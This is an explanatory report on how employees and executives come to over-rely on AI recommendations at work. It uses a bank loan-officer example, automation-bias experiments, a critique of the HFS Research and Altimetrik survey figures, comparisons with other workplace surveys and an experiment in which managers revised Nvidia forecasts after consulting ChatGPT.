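# Employee over-reliance on AI in organisational decisions: how deference arises, how leaders see it and how it is measured

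## What counts as relying too much on AI at work?

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong and the person could have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice in favour of a worse answer. Both ideas come from research on pilots and plant operators who worked with automated instruments, and researchers now apply them to doctors, programmers, managers and other staff who make decisions with AI recommendations. HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI* (2026), a survey report produced with the technology-services company Altimetrik, found that 46% of executives surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that employees may rely too heavily on AI when making decisions. Frequently following an AI's advice is not necessarily over-reliance, because the employee may be right to follow it.

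Suppose a small firm applies to a bank for a loan. Before the credit officer decides, she sees an AI system's recommendation to approve or decline. She also has the firm's accounts and payment history, and she can telephone the owner. No decision takes effect until she signs. People in the field call this arrangement, in which a person reviews or approves an AI's output before it takes effect, a human in the loop. In the HFS survey, 53% of executives put it among their organisation's top three ways of building trust in AI.

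### Four outcomes

Suppose every loan application has a right answer, because the firm either would repay or would not. The AI's recommendation is then right or wrong, and the officer follows it or rejects it. The table shows what happens when the AI recommends approval.

| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: a sound firm gets its loan | Under-reliance: the bank turns a sound firm away |
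| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the bank lends to a firm that cannot repay | Appropriate reliance: the officer stops a bad loan |

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which an employee can do consistently only if she can tell the two apart. Under-reliance gets less attention in boardrooms than over-reliance, but it can do as much harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths.

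The table leaves out what the officer thought before she saw the recommendation. Suppose two officers both approve a bad loan after an AI recommends it. One had noticed a hole in the accounts and meant to decline, but changed her mind. The other had missed the hole and would have approved the loan anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that researchers disagree about cases like the second officer's. Ten of the experiments take what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision, so both officers over-relied. Another ten also consider the person's own first answer. On that stricter view, only the first officer over-relied, because her colleague had already made the mistake before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses the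 stricter definition.

The stricter view isolates the harm that the advice did and gives a clear meaning to "could have done better", but it probably misses some cases of over-reliance. The second officer might have gone back to the accounts if the AI had not agreed with her, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. The stricter view is also hard to apply in practice. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, but an officer who opens a file with the recommendation already on the screen leaves no first answer to compare.

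### Why heavy use is not over-reliance

How often a loan officer consults the AI or accepts its recommendations does not determine which cell of the table she falls in. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a simple calculation, applied here to 300 loan applications. The AI is right on 200 of them, and the officer follows it on 200. If those are the same 200, she has accepted all the good advice and corrected all the bad, so she gets every case right. If she instead follows the AI on all 100 cases where it is wrong and on only 100 where it is right, she gets 100 cases right. Her rate of agreement is 66.7% either way, but her accuracy is 100% in the first case and 33.3% in the second.

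An officer who accepts every AI recommendation may be acting sensibly. Suppose the AI is right on 95 of 100 applications and the officer, working alone, is right on 85. If she follows every recommendation, five decisions are wrong. If she overrides ten at random to show independence, she will on average reverse nine or ten correct ones and fix at most one wrong one, leaving about 86 correct decisions. Overriding helps only if she has some way of telling which recommendations are wrong.

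*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separates this from the ability to tell, from the available information, when the AI is likely to be wrong. Poor decisions can come from a problem with either. An officer who follows the AI too often for her level of skill needs to follow it less. If her problem is instead that she cannot tell good advice from bad, following it less would make her decisions worse, and she needs better information or more practice at reading it.

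Raees and Papangelis would still not call it appropriate to accept everything the AI recommends, even where doing so raises accuracy, because the person is not telling good advice from bad. The bank's loan officer over-relied on the AI in all five bad loans if the warning signs were in the files and she had the skill and time to find them. If nobody in her position could have seen the problem, the fault is in the AI, and blaming her judgment will not fix it.

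### Trust, use, reliance and deference

Everyday talk about AI at work mixes up trust, use and reliance, which can vary independently. Trust is an attitude, in this case the officer's belief that the system will help her when the outcome is uncertain. Use is how often she opens the tool. Reliance is what she does in a particular case, when the AI's output wholly or partly determines her decision. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats overreliance as an action rather than a feeling. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to act differently.

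Trust and reliance influence each other, but only loosely. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affected how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it. Ibrahim and colleagues list other reasons to rely on a system, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. An officer with forty files to clear by Friday may follow a tool she thinks is mediocre. Her answer to a survey question about trust would then be a poor guide to how much she relies on the tool.

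Deference is a narrower idea than reliance. An officer defers when she adopts the AI's answer in place of her own judgment, without weighing it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) ties deference to the belief that the other party is more capable than oneself. That is surely one motive, and others are haste and the wish to avoid explaining an override to a manager. Deference is hard to see from outside because an officer who studied the accounts and agreed with the AI leaves the same record as one who clicked "approve" without opening them.

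Deference does not always lead to over-reliance. Deferring to correct advice produces a correct decision, and an officer can also follow wrong advice after weighing it carefully and finding it persuasive. But when she defers, her results can be no better than the AI's. Deference may also do harm over months. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgment and learning. They warn that both can erode skill.

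### Automation bias

People who work with automated aids tend to favour the machine's output over other evidence, including what they can see for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the research programme that established the term began in aviation. *Automation*, psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center on work with Kathleen Mosier in the 1990s, describes two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not alert them to it. Skitka's group later studied the same questions outside aviation, using written scenarios about driving a car and running a nuclear power plant.

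One of the experiments put 80 students through a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they had to press the right button for each of 100 events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, then made the aid stay silent on six events and give a wrong instruction on six others.

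Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those who had worked without it from the start. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. This was a clear case of over-reliance, because the correct information was on the same screen and participants knew that it was more dependable than the aid. On average, they guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, so excessive trust in its general accuracy cannot fully explain the errors.

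Yet the group with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 88.67 against 83.68 for the group without it, because the aid prevented more errors than it created. A manager who looked only at the twelve planted failures would have removed the aid and made performance worse. The participants were students pressing buttons for course credit, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about loan decisions, but the experiment shows that a tool can cause over-reliance and still improve performance overall.

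At the bank, the officer commits the first kind of error when she approves a loan on the AI's recommendation even though the accounts in front of her show that the firm is insolvent. She commits the second when the AI, which is supposed to flag forged documents, raises no flag and she doesn't check them herself. This omission has no obvious place in the four-outcome table because the AI gave no advice for her to follow or reject, but she still treated the lack of a flag as advice. Human review offers little protection against either error if the reviewer checks only what the AI points out.

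### Two different complaints

HFS Research worded the strongest answer to its question as a concern that "employees may defer to AI even when human judgment is needed". Human judgment might be needed because the AI may be wrong and someone has to catch the mistake, or because a person ought to make the decision however good the AI is. The wording does not separate these two reasons. Phil Fersht, the chief analyst of HFS Research, does not separate them either when he says that employees stop questioning AI if leaders do not define what it decides and what people own, and calls the result "abdication". Employees who stop questioning AI let its errors through, but abdication is a failure to own a decision, which can happen even when the AI makes no error.

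Ibrahim and colleagues report that scholars commonly define overreliance as either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when doing so is undesirable. It is clearer to reserve "over-reliance" for the first and treat the second as a complaint about ownership.

Both complaints can arise at the bank. If the credit officer approves a loan that the accounts plainly ruled out, her manager has an error complaint, because the AI was wrong and nobody noticed. Now suppose the bank also uses an AI to assess staff, and the manager confirms its recommendation to dismiss the officer without having read it. The officer can object that nobody considered her case and that the person who signed the letter cannot give the reasons for it. A more accurate system would not answer this objection, which she could make even if the assessment were correct by every standard the bank applies.

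According to the National Law Review, the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the contract or account of someone who finds work through an app such as Uber or Deliveroo. The rule makes no exception for accurate software. Platforms must also give oversight of their automated systems to people with the competence, training and authority to override them. Under the directive's text, workers can ask for a review of certain decisions, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

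Most member states have not yet brought these rights into force through national law. The deadline for adopting the directive was 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed the required laws. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that all but four countries missed the deadline.

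Only the complaint about errors can be tested by counting errors. The bank can take a sample of past loans, establish which recommendations were wrong, and see how many of those the officers followed. It should also count the good recommendations they rejected, or it will reward officers for overriding the AI even when it was right. Even then the count is incomplete, because the bank can't know whether a firm it turned away would have repaid. For some workplace judgments, such as which of two advertising campaigns is more original, there may be no correct answer to check against, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is harder to detect in such cases.

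An ownership complaint calls for different evidence, because even an error rate of zero would not settle it. The bank would have to look at its decision rights, meaning the written rules on who or what decides a given matter and who may overrule it. It would then have to find out whether the manager who signed the dismissal had the authority to refuse, had read the case and could explain the outcome to the person who lost her job.

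## What did the survey behind the "nearly half" figure ask, and what did executives answer?

HFS Research asked 505 senior executives how worried they were about employee over-reliance on AI, and 46% chose one of the two answers that expressed concern. The figure did not come from counting errors or checking decision rights. *Humans at the Helm of AI*, which the firm published in April 2026, states that nearly half of leaders say their employees are deferring to AI where human judgment is required, a stronger claim than any of the survey's answer options.

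### The question and its five answers

The survey asked executives how concerned they were that employees may rely too heavily on AI when making decisions. In its chart of the results, HFS Research gives each level of concern a description of how employees use AI.

| Answer | Share of executives | Description attached to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 16% | Employees may defer to AI even when human judgment is needed |
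| Somewhat concerned | 30% | Reliance is increasing and needs closer oversight |
| Not sure | 27% | Reliance varies across teams |
| Not very concerned | 13% | Employees still balance AI with their own judgment |
| Not concerned at all | 15% | Employees use AI appropriately |

Rounding takes the total to 101%. In numbers of people, about 80 executives chose the strongest answer and about 150 the next.

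Only the strongest answer mentions employees deferring to AI where human judgment is needed, and its wording is that they "may" do so. The 30% who were somewhat concerned chose an answer about reliance increasing and needing closer oversight. If the bank's credit officers consulted the AI on a tenth of their files last year and half of them this year, an executive there could choose this answer without knowing of any bad loan the AI had caused. Reliance can grow because a tool has improved or because more staff have access to it, and wanting closer oversight of a growing practice is ordinary caution.

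HFS strengthened the claim in two stages. The survey question is about what employees may do, but HFS added "already" in the chart's title, "46% of leaders are concerned employees are already over-relying on AI". In the accompanying text, HFS also dropped the concern and wrote that nearly half of executives "say employees are deferring to AI even when human judgment is required". At most 16% said something close to that, and they were describing a possibility. In a later recap of a webinar about the survey, *AI doesn’t need better models; it needs braver leaders* (2026), HFS Research wrote more carefully that 46% of leaders "worry about over-reliance".

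The middle answer is hard to interpret. Reliance on AI surely varies across teams at almost every large company, and an executive who knows how it varies is not unsure. The 27% may include some people who have no idea what their staff do and others who know that marketing relies heavily on AI and the legal department hardly uses it. An executive who is very worried about one team and relaxed about the rest could reasonably choose any of the first three answers.

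Even so, more executives were concerned (about 46%) than were not (28%). Among those who took a side, about 62% were concerned. This is evidence of how executives feel, and companies that sell AI tools or train staff to use them have good reason to take it seriously.

It is also unclear whether the executives saw the descriptions when they answered or HFS added them to the chart afterwards. If the executives saw only the levels of concern, none of them, including the 16%, said anything about deference.

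### Who answered, and who paid

The webinar's slides contain most of what HFS has disclosed about its respondents. According to HFS, they were at vice-president level or above, with titles including chief executive, chief operating officer, head of human resources and head of technology. They worked in financial services, healthcare, manufacturing, retail and technology. Footnotes on several slides describe them as executives "driving AI initiatives".

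People who run AI programmes know a lot about budgets and plans, but they may rarely watch a credit officer work through a file. They were not especially confident about their own decisions either. On another slide, 73% are concerned that AI sometimes recommends actions that make them uncomfortable, and only 47% say they understand how AI influences the decisions they are responsible for. Executives who lack that understanding are probably not reliable judges of how AI influences other people's decisions.

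The word "employees" in the question also covers people who may hardly use AI at work. When HFS asked how far AI had spread, 46% of executives (coincidentally the same as the reliance figure) said their organisation was applying it in individual teams. Only 13% said they managed it as a standard capability across the organisation. HFS compared organisations at the two ends of this scale on other questions, such as speed of decisions and clarity of ownership, but it published no such comparison for reliance. The published results therefore don't show whether worry is highest where staff use AI most or where they have barely started.

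HFS's slide about the study's design describes the companies as "Fortune 2000 organizations across the US", while other slides and the report refer to the Global 2000, the usual name for Forbes magazine's ranking of the world's largest public companies. Both could be true if HFS surveyed only the American companies on the global list, but the results would then describe only American workplaces. HFS Research's *AI Transformation* (2026), a Forbes column that the firm reposted on its site, nevertheless presents the study as a global survey of 500 companies. HFS has not said how many companies took part. Several executives may have come from the same one, so a statement that 18% of organisations do something means that 18% of executives said so.

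HFS says it produced the report in partnership with Altimetrik, while the Forbes column and *Why AI velocity is outrunning human control*, a trade-press article in CIO and Leader, say Altimetrik commissioned it. Altimetrik sells engineering services and a software platform, and *Altimetrik*, a partner listing by OpenAI, says the company helps enterprises "build, govern, and scale AI". It therefore stands to gain when executives conclude that their AI needs better governance. The investment firm TPG bought a majority stake in Altimetrik, and the webinar's speakers included Altimetrik's chief executive and the chair of TPG's AI advisory work.

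HFS has its own commercial interests. HFS Research's *HFS Engagement Programs for Services and Technology Providers* lists collaborative research as a benefit for paying technology companies and offers to help them "change the industry narrative". The webinar recap ends by inviting companies that are unsure who should own their AI decisions to hire HFS.

None of this is evidence that anyone tampered with the answers, and some results are awkward for the sponsor, Altimetrik. Eighty percent of executives said it was unclear who is responsible when an AI partner makes the wrong call, and Altimetrik is such a partner. Wording and emphasis are the more realistic worry. The answer option for mild concern also included a need for closer oversight, so an executive who was slightly worried but thought existing checks were adequate had no suitable option.

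### What happens when AI and people disagree

HFS also asked how organisations typically make decisions when an AI's recommendation differs from human judgment. Of the executives, 26% said human judgment ultimately prevails, 30% said joint reviews settle the matter, 29% said it depends on the function or process, 14% said AI recommendations often carry more weight, and 1% said decisions default to automation.

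This question is closer to behaviour than the one about concern, because it is about what usually happens. Executives at about 15% of organisations reported that the AI tends to prevail over staff. A similar share, 16%, were very concerned about deference, but HFS has not published how the two sets of answers overlap, so these may not be the same executives. Letting the AI prevail is not necessarily a mistake, since it may be right more often than the staff.

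HFS concluded that at three in four enterprises the question of who wins "has no documented answer", although the executives were not asked about documents in this question. A bank might have written rules that send disputed loans to two senior officers and let fraud software block a stolen card at once. An executive there could truthfully answer that joint reviews decide, or that it depends on the process, and HFS would count the bank among those without a documented answer. CIO and Leader's article makes the opposite inference, treating the answer that human judgment prevails as evidence of a clear rule, when it reports that only 26% of organisations have one.

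The next result concerns how well people understand the AI they work with. HFS asked how well "leaders and teams" understand how AI decisions are made, and 18% of executives answered that they have clear visibility into how the AI arrives at them. The other answers were:

- 26% said people receive explanations but rely heavily on experts to interpret them
- 32% said people understand the outputs but not the reasoning
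- 18% said people lack consistent visibility
- 7% said people often rely on AI decisions they do not fully understand

HFS wrote that only 18% can interrogate the decisions they are supposed to be overriding. CIO and Leader's article reports that 82% of the human reviewers lack the visibility to do so, which treats a share of executives as a share of reviewers. The 82% also includes the 26% of organisations where people get explanations with an expert's help, which is how many companies handle tax or legal advice. Only the answer chosen by 7% of executives describes people relying on something they do not understand.

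These figures matter because many organisations depend on human review. HFS calls the human in the loop the "primary" mechanism for 53% of enterprises, but those executives only put it in their top three, and some may have ranked it third. HFS also says enterprises have invested least in this mechanism, but it published no question about investment.

The slides also carry a result that is missing from the full report. They list six skills with the share of executives who chose each:

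| Skill | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Interpreting AI-generated insights | 45% |
| Understanding where human oversight is required | 42% |
| Ethical reasoning and judgment | 41% |
| Creative scenario exploration | 39% |
| Adaptability and continuous learning | 37% |
| The ability to challenge or question AI | 20% |

Altimetrik's *Only 14% of Enterprises Have a Clear AI Strategy*, the press release for the report, describes the ability to challenge AI, the last row, as "dead last" among the capabilities executives value. HFS has not published the question, which might have asked which skills matter most, which are hardest to find or which the company plans to teach. A low score would mean something different in each case. If executives do undervalue the ability to challenge AI, that would help explain why employees defer to it, since few people practise a skill that their employer ignores.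 The shares add up to 224%, so executives chose a little over two of these skills each on average. Someone who picked oversight and ethical judgment may have thought that challenging the AI was part of both.

HFS Research later surveyed 302 executives with the consultancy EY for *The operating model tipping point*. The remarks it printed give some idea of what worries executives about deference. One reported watching a team defer to AI tools it did not fully understand. Another said that people stop second-guessing AI outputs "because they've been right so often", which could equally describe staff who have learned from experience that a tool is good. HFS did not count how many executives made either kind of remark. In the same survey, only 12% said that a human is always accountable when an AI-influenced decision turns out badly.

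### Executives answering for employees

HFS surveyed no employees for *Humans at the Helm of AI*, but it presents several results as if it had. In the clearest case, it asked executives: "How do you believe employees perceive their role in your organization's AI journey?" Seven percent chose the answer that employees feel in control and are shaping outcomes. Under the heading for this result, HFS reported that "Only 7% of employees feel in control and shaping outcomes". The 7% is the share of executives who chose that answer, not the share of employees who feel in control. If a third of employees felt in control, and every executive knew this but chose the answer that fitted the majority, the reported figure would be 0%.

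Executives' answers about employees' fear were also reported as employees' own. HFS asked executives which barriers most limit employees from gaining confidence in using AI, and 52% named "perceived stigma or fear of being replaced". The shares add up to 190%, so executives could name more than one barrier. HFS introduced the result with the words "Ask employees what is stopping them". Altimetrik's press release then reported that 52% of employees say fear of replacement is their biggest barrier, which left out stigma and turned one of several barriers into the biggest. The Forbes column later reported that 52% of employees were scared that AI was only there to replace them. The often-repeated claim that 72% of employees fear being judged if an experiment with AI fails also comes from these 505 executives.

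Executives' beliefs about their staff can still be informative. A head of human resources may have read recent staff survey results, and a manager who has watched people avoid a new tool has some reason to think they are nervous. But employees may hide fear from the people who decide their pay, and executives may blame fear when the tool isn't very useful. Researchers who survey only executives can't check which of these has happened.

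### Figures that do not match

The most serious inconsistency in the report concerns deference. A diagram near the end shows the steps from a lack of confidence inside the organisation to deference towards outside partners. Its middle column reads "75% of teams defer to AI rather than their own judgment", and the next column gives 75% again for deferring to partners. The text beside the diagram reports only one such result, which is that teams at 75% of organisations defer to partners because they do not feel confident enough to question what the AI recommends. Altimetrik's press release also gives the 75% as deference to external partners.

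HFS has not published the question, so the 75% for deference to AI could be a mistake in the diagram or a loose reading of a question that mentioned both partners and AI. It would also be strange for only 15% of executives to report that the AI usually wins a disagreement if three-quarters of teams put the AI's answer ahead of their own judgment. The 75% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how often employees defer to AI.

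Even as a result about partners, the 75% is difficult to interpret, because the statement combines a behaviour (deferring to partners) with a reason for it (lack of confidence). An executive whose teams follow a partner's advice because the partner knows more would agree with the behaviour but not the reason.

The report and the slides also disagree about the barriers to confidence. Both give results for the same question and the same 505 executives.

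| Barrier | Full report | Webinar slides |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma or fear of being replaced | 52% | 52% |
| Fear of mistakes or negative visibility | 35% | 35% |
| Unclear policies | 17% | 28% |
| Insufficient access to AI tools | 25% | 22% |
| Lack of time | 13% | 19% |

The gap on policies amounts to about 55 people, far too many to be a rounding error. HFS may have merged answers differently or used an earlier version of the data, but it has not explained why the figures differ. The difference affects what a company might do about the problem. In the full report, unclear policies rank fifth of seven barriers, behind a lack of relevant examples and insufficient access to tools. They rank third on the slides, which leave out the lack of examples.

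In another discrepancy, the webinar recap states that 40% of leaders have a formal AI strategy, but the report found that 14% have a clear one and 39% are still developing theirs. The figure for concern about reliance is 46% in the report, the slides and the recap, so none of these discrepancies directly affects it. However, they suggest that nobody checked the numbers very carefully before publication.

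### What HFS has not published

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body for survey researchers, sets out in *Disclosure Standards* (2026) what pollsters should disclose with any public result: the sponsor, the exact question wording, how the researchers found and recruited respondents, the survey dates, any weighting and a statement of limitations. The current version dates from June 2026, two months after the HFS report, but the 2021 version already required all of these.

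HFS named its partner, gave the number of respondents and printed the wording of many questions. It does not appear to have published a full questionnaire or a method note, and the report includes no survey dates, recruitment method, weighting or limitations. The missing recruitment method matters most. HFS might have approached its own clients and contacts, used a commercial panel of executives or chosen companies at random. People who already follow HFS's work may have absorbed its view that companies are losing control of AI, which would make a sample full of them more worried than executives in general.

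For a simple random sample of 505, the usual margin of error on the 46% would be about 4 percentage points either way. AAPOR's standards allow such a margin for a non-random sample only if the researchers explain the statistical model behind it. HFS gives no margin, and readers have no sound basis for calculating one, because the usual formula accounts only for chance variation in random sampling. It would not correct for a sample that over-represented worried executives.

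AAPOR also asks researchers to disclose earlier questions that might have influenced an answer. In the report, the result on reliance comes straight after results on fear, lack of confidence, short training and "AI imposter syndrome", HFS's term for employees feeling they do not know enough to use AI confidently. If HFS asked the questions in that order, the executives had spent several minutes thinking about their employees' weaknesses before the question about over-reliance. That could easily have pushed some of them from "not sure" to "somewhat concerned".

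## Who says they defer to AI more, employees or their leaders?

Leaders are about twice as likely as the staff who work under them to say they defer to AI. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody). Charter asked people at every level about themselves, whereas HFS had asked executives how much they worried about their employees' over-reliance.

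### Rank and trust in AI

Charter's respondents worked at companies with at least 100 employees. They included 2,952 individual contributors, 1,547 managers and 503 executives, ranging from vice presidents to owners and founders. The gap between executives and individual contributors is far too wide to be due to chance, but the two-point gap between executives and managers could be. The main difference therefore seems to be between people who manage others and people who don't. The headlines were about executives, but middle managers gave much the same answer, and most companies have many more of them.

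Two-thirds of the executives did not say they trusted AI over themselves. Those who did may sometimes be right to, because executives have to decide on matters they know little about. An AI may well know more about German employment law, for example, than a chief executive in Ohio. Peck points out that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions.

Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports that executives in the same survey were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. Executives were also more likely to say they always or usually check AI output before using it (81%, against 71% of workers). Yet they were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted.

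People who check AI output more often can also end up using more output they doubt, because checking is how they come to doubt it. But executives reported checking only slightly more often than workers, which can't explain much of a threefold difference. Many executives evidently notice a problem and use the output anyway. That isn't strictly deference, since they have assessed the output and found it lacking. The ratio also doesn't show how common the habit is, because 3.3 times as likely could mean 10% against 3% or 66% against 20%.

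Brian Elliott, a former Slack executive who co-wrote Charter's report, offers several explanations. He suggests that executives have less fear of losing their jobs over a mistake, which would make them readier to use an answer they doubt. He also argues that AI is good at the summaries and high-level answers leaders often need, while its gaps are easier to see in the specifics their staff deal with. He also blames pressure to move fast and have all the answers, which suits what he calls the "seldom wrong, never in doubt" habit of some executives. He gives the example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her on it, trusting the tool over a colleague who spent weeks on the work.

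Elliott's point about the kind of question leaders ask could explain their higher trust in AI in two ways, and Charter's figures fit both. If leaders ask questions that AI answers well, their higher trust is partly deserved. But they may also trust it because somebody else discovers the errors. Elliott describes technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and expect their teams to turn it into a working product quickly. The teams then run into problems that the executives never saw.

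### Why other surveys seem to disagree

Other surveys of employees give very different impressions. GoTo, which sells communications and IT software, reported in its press release *Half of Employees Say They Rely Too Much on AI* that 50% of employees said they relied too much on AI. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, in which 97% of workers turned to human judgment first when making a decision.

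Surveys of leaders differ just as much. Finance Derivative's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI* reports a survey for the data-streaming company Confluent, in which 70% of UK leaders said they second-guess their own judgment when it conflicts with an AI's recommendation. In Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), only 1% of top executives said they tend to follow the AI when it contradicts them.

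Desmarais, in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust*, reports on an older and much larger study by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne. It found that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems and that 56% of employees had made mistakes at work because they used AI without checking the results.

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result | Sponsor's business |
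|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, in Peck | 5,002 US office workers who use AI, August 2026 | Trusting AI more than one's own judgment | Executives 32.8%, managers 34.8%, individual contributors 16.3% | Workplace research and media |
| GoTo | 1,250 knowledge workers and 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | Relying too much on AI; having started to trust it more than one's own judgment | 50% and 28% of employees | Communications and IT software |
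| Resume Now, in O'Bannon | More than 1,000 US workers, whether or not they use AI | The first step in making a work decision | Own judgment 74%, colleagues or managers 23%, AI 3% | AI résumé builder |
| Confluent, in Finance Derivative | 200 UK chief executives and other top leaders | Second-guessing oneself when AI disagrees; using AI for most decisions | 70% and 62% | Data streaming |
| Capgemini Research Institute | 500 top executives, August to September 2025 | The usual response when AI contradicts one's judgment | Follow it 1%, override it 16%, something in between 83% | Consulting and technology services |
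| KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in Desmarais | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries, winter of 2024–25 | Willingness to trust AI; mistakes from unchecked AI use at work | 46% and 56% | Consulting (KPMG) |

Most of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. Resume Now's survey shows this best, because it asked the same people about relying on AI in several ways and got very different results. Only 3% turned to AI first when making a decision, and 7% relied on it most for urgent, high-stakes decisions, but 28% said they would follow an AI over a coworker if the two gave conflicting answers. A quarter of the sample did not use AI at work, but leaving them out would raise the 3% only to about 4%.

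Workers who start with their own judgment can still defer to AI later. A credit officer who meant to decline a loan but changed her mind after seeing the AI's recommendation could truthfully tell Resume Now that her own judgment came first. The survey's 97% is therefore weak evidence that workers resist bad advice, although it does suggest that few hand over a decision before thinking about it.

People answering GoTo's question about relying "too much" on AI decide for themselves how much is too much. Someone who has AI draft every email may feel she relies on it too much while still thinking her own judgment is better. This probably explains why 50% of employees said they relied on AI too much but only 28% said they had begun to trust it over themselves. The 28% is close to Charter's results, which come to about 24% across all three ranks combined.

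GoTo also found that 43% of employees had used AI content that they suspected was poor or might contain errors. Executives can't be 3.3 times as likely as those employees to do this, because that would be 142% of executives. Charter must have measured something narrower, perhaps counting only people who do this regularly, while GoTo counted anyone who had ever done it.

The two surveys of leaders are more compatible than their headlines make them seem. A leader who second-guesses herself has doubts but may still keep her original view. Executives in Capgemini's survey chose from five responses, only two of which decided whose view prevailed. The other three were to discuss the matter with the team (27%), have the AI repeat the analysis or produce a new recommendation (17%), or share their reasoning with the AI and work towards a better decision (39%).

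Capgemini counts the last two as collaboration. But the 39% would include both an executive who argues with an AI and comes round to its view and one who talks it out of a mistake. Capgemini also mentions a Harvard study which found that questioning an AI can make it more persuasive. Among executives whose answers did show whether they followed or overrode the AI, overriding was much more common. These answers were about strategic decisions, such as mergers and entering new markets, and few executives would want to admit that they simply followed an AI's recommendation on those.

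Confluent's finding that 62% use AI for most decisions also depends heavily on phrasing. Finance Derivative says these leaders use AI "to make the majority of their decisions" and that "millions" of UK bosses have handed off key responsibilities, which is a large claim to draw from 200 people. Sim, in *Have AI Tools Become Executives New Sounding Boards?*, says the same 62% use AI for most decisions and presents it as a sounding board. A leader who used AI to look something up before a decision would count as using it, without having handed the decision over. Confluent sells real-time data, and its survey also found that 91% of leaders would feel more confident in AI that ran on such data.

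Of these surveys, the KPMG and Melbourne one comes closest to measuring over-reliance, because it includes mistakes that people attribute to unchecked AI output. Its results also suggest that people rely on tools they do not much trust, although the two percentages cover different groups, since the 46% includes people who don't use AI at work. The data are about two years old, and both the tools and people's habits have changed a good deal since then.

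### What happened when leaders consulted ChatGPT

*Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, reports an experiment on nearly 300 managers and executives rather than a survey of their habits. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the design. Each participant looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Participants were then randomly assigned either to discuss the forecast in small groups of peers or to consult ChatGPT, with instructions not to talk to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

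The groups had started with similar expectations. Participants who consulted ChatGPT then raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by an average of $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, and the peer groups' revised forecasts were significantly more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while participants who had talked to peers became less likely to give them.

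The shift in the forecasts is good evidence that ChatGPT influenced experienced managers, because they were randomly assigned to consult it. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because every forecast was for the same share over the same month, so the comparison between groups depended on a single price. If Nvidia had jumped that month, the same optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without help, so some of the change may have come from having a second attempt.

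Other research makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extrapolate too much from recent trends when forecasting share returns, and that their forecasts are too optimistic. Nvidia's price had been rising steeply, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. A model that extrapolated from that rise would push forecasts upward, which is the direction they moved.

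The ChatGPT group over-relied on average under the stricter definition, which takes account of a person's own first answer, because its members had done better before they saw the advice. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the detail and confidence of ChatGPT's answers impressed many executives, who then gave those answers more weight than their own judgment. This resembles what a third of Charter's executives said about themselves. But the experiment included no junior staff, so it can't show whether leaders are more likely to over-rely on AI than the people who work for them.

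Confluent also found that 65% of UK leaders think decision-making has become less collaborative since they adopted AI, and 46% said they now rely on AI more than on their colleagues' advice. The improvement in the peer groups suggests that a company may lose a working check if AI replaces conversations with colleagues, even where the AI's advice is no worse than theirs would have been. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend using AI for a first assessment that a team then debates.

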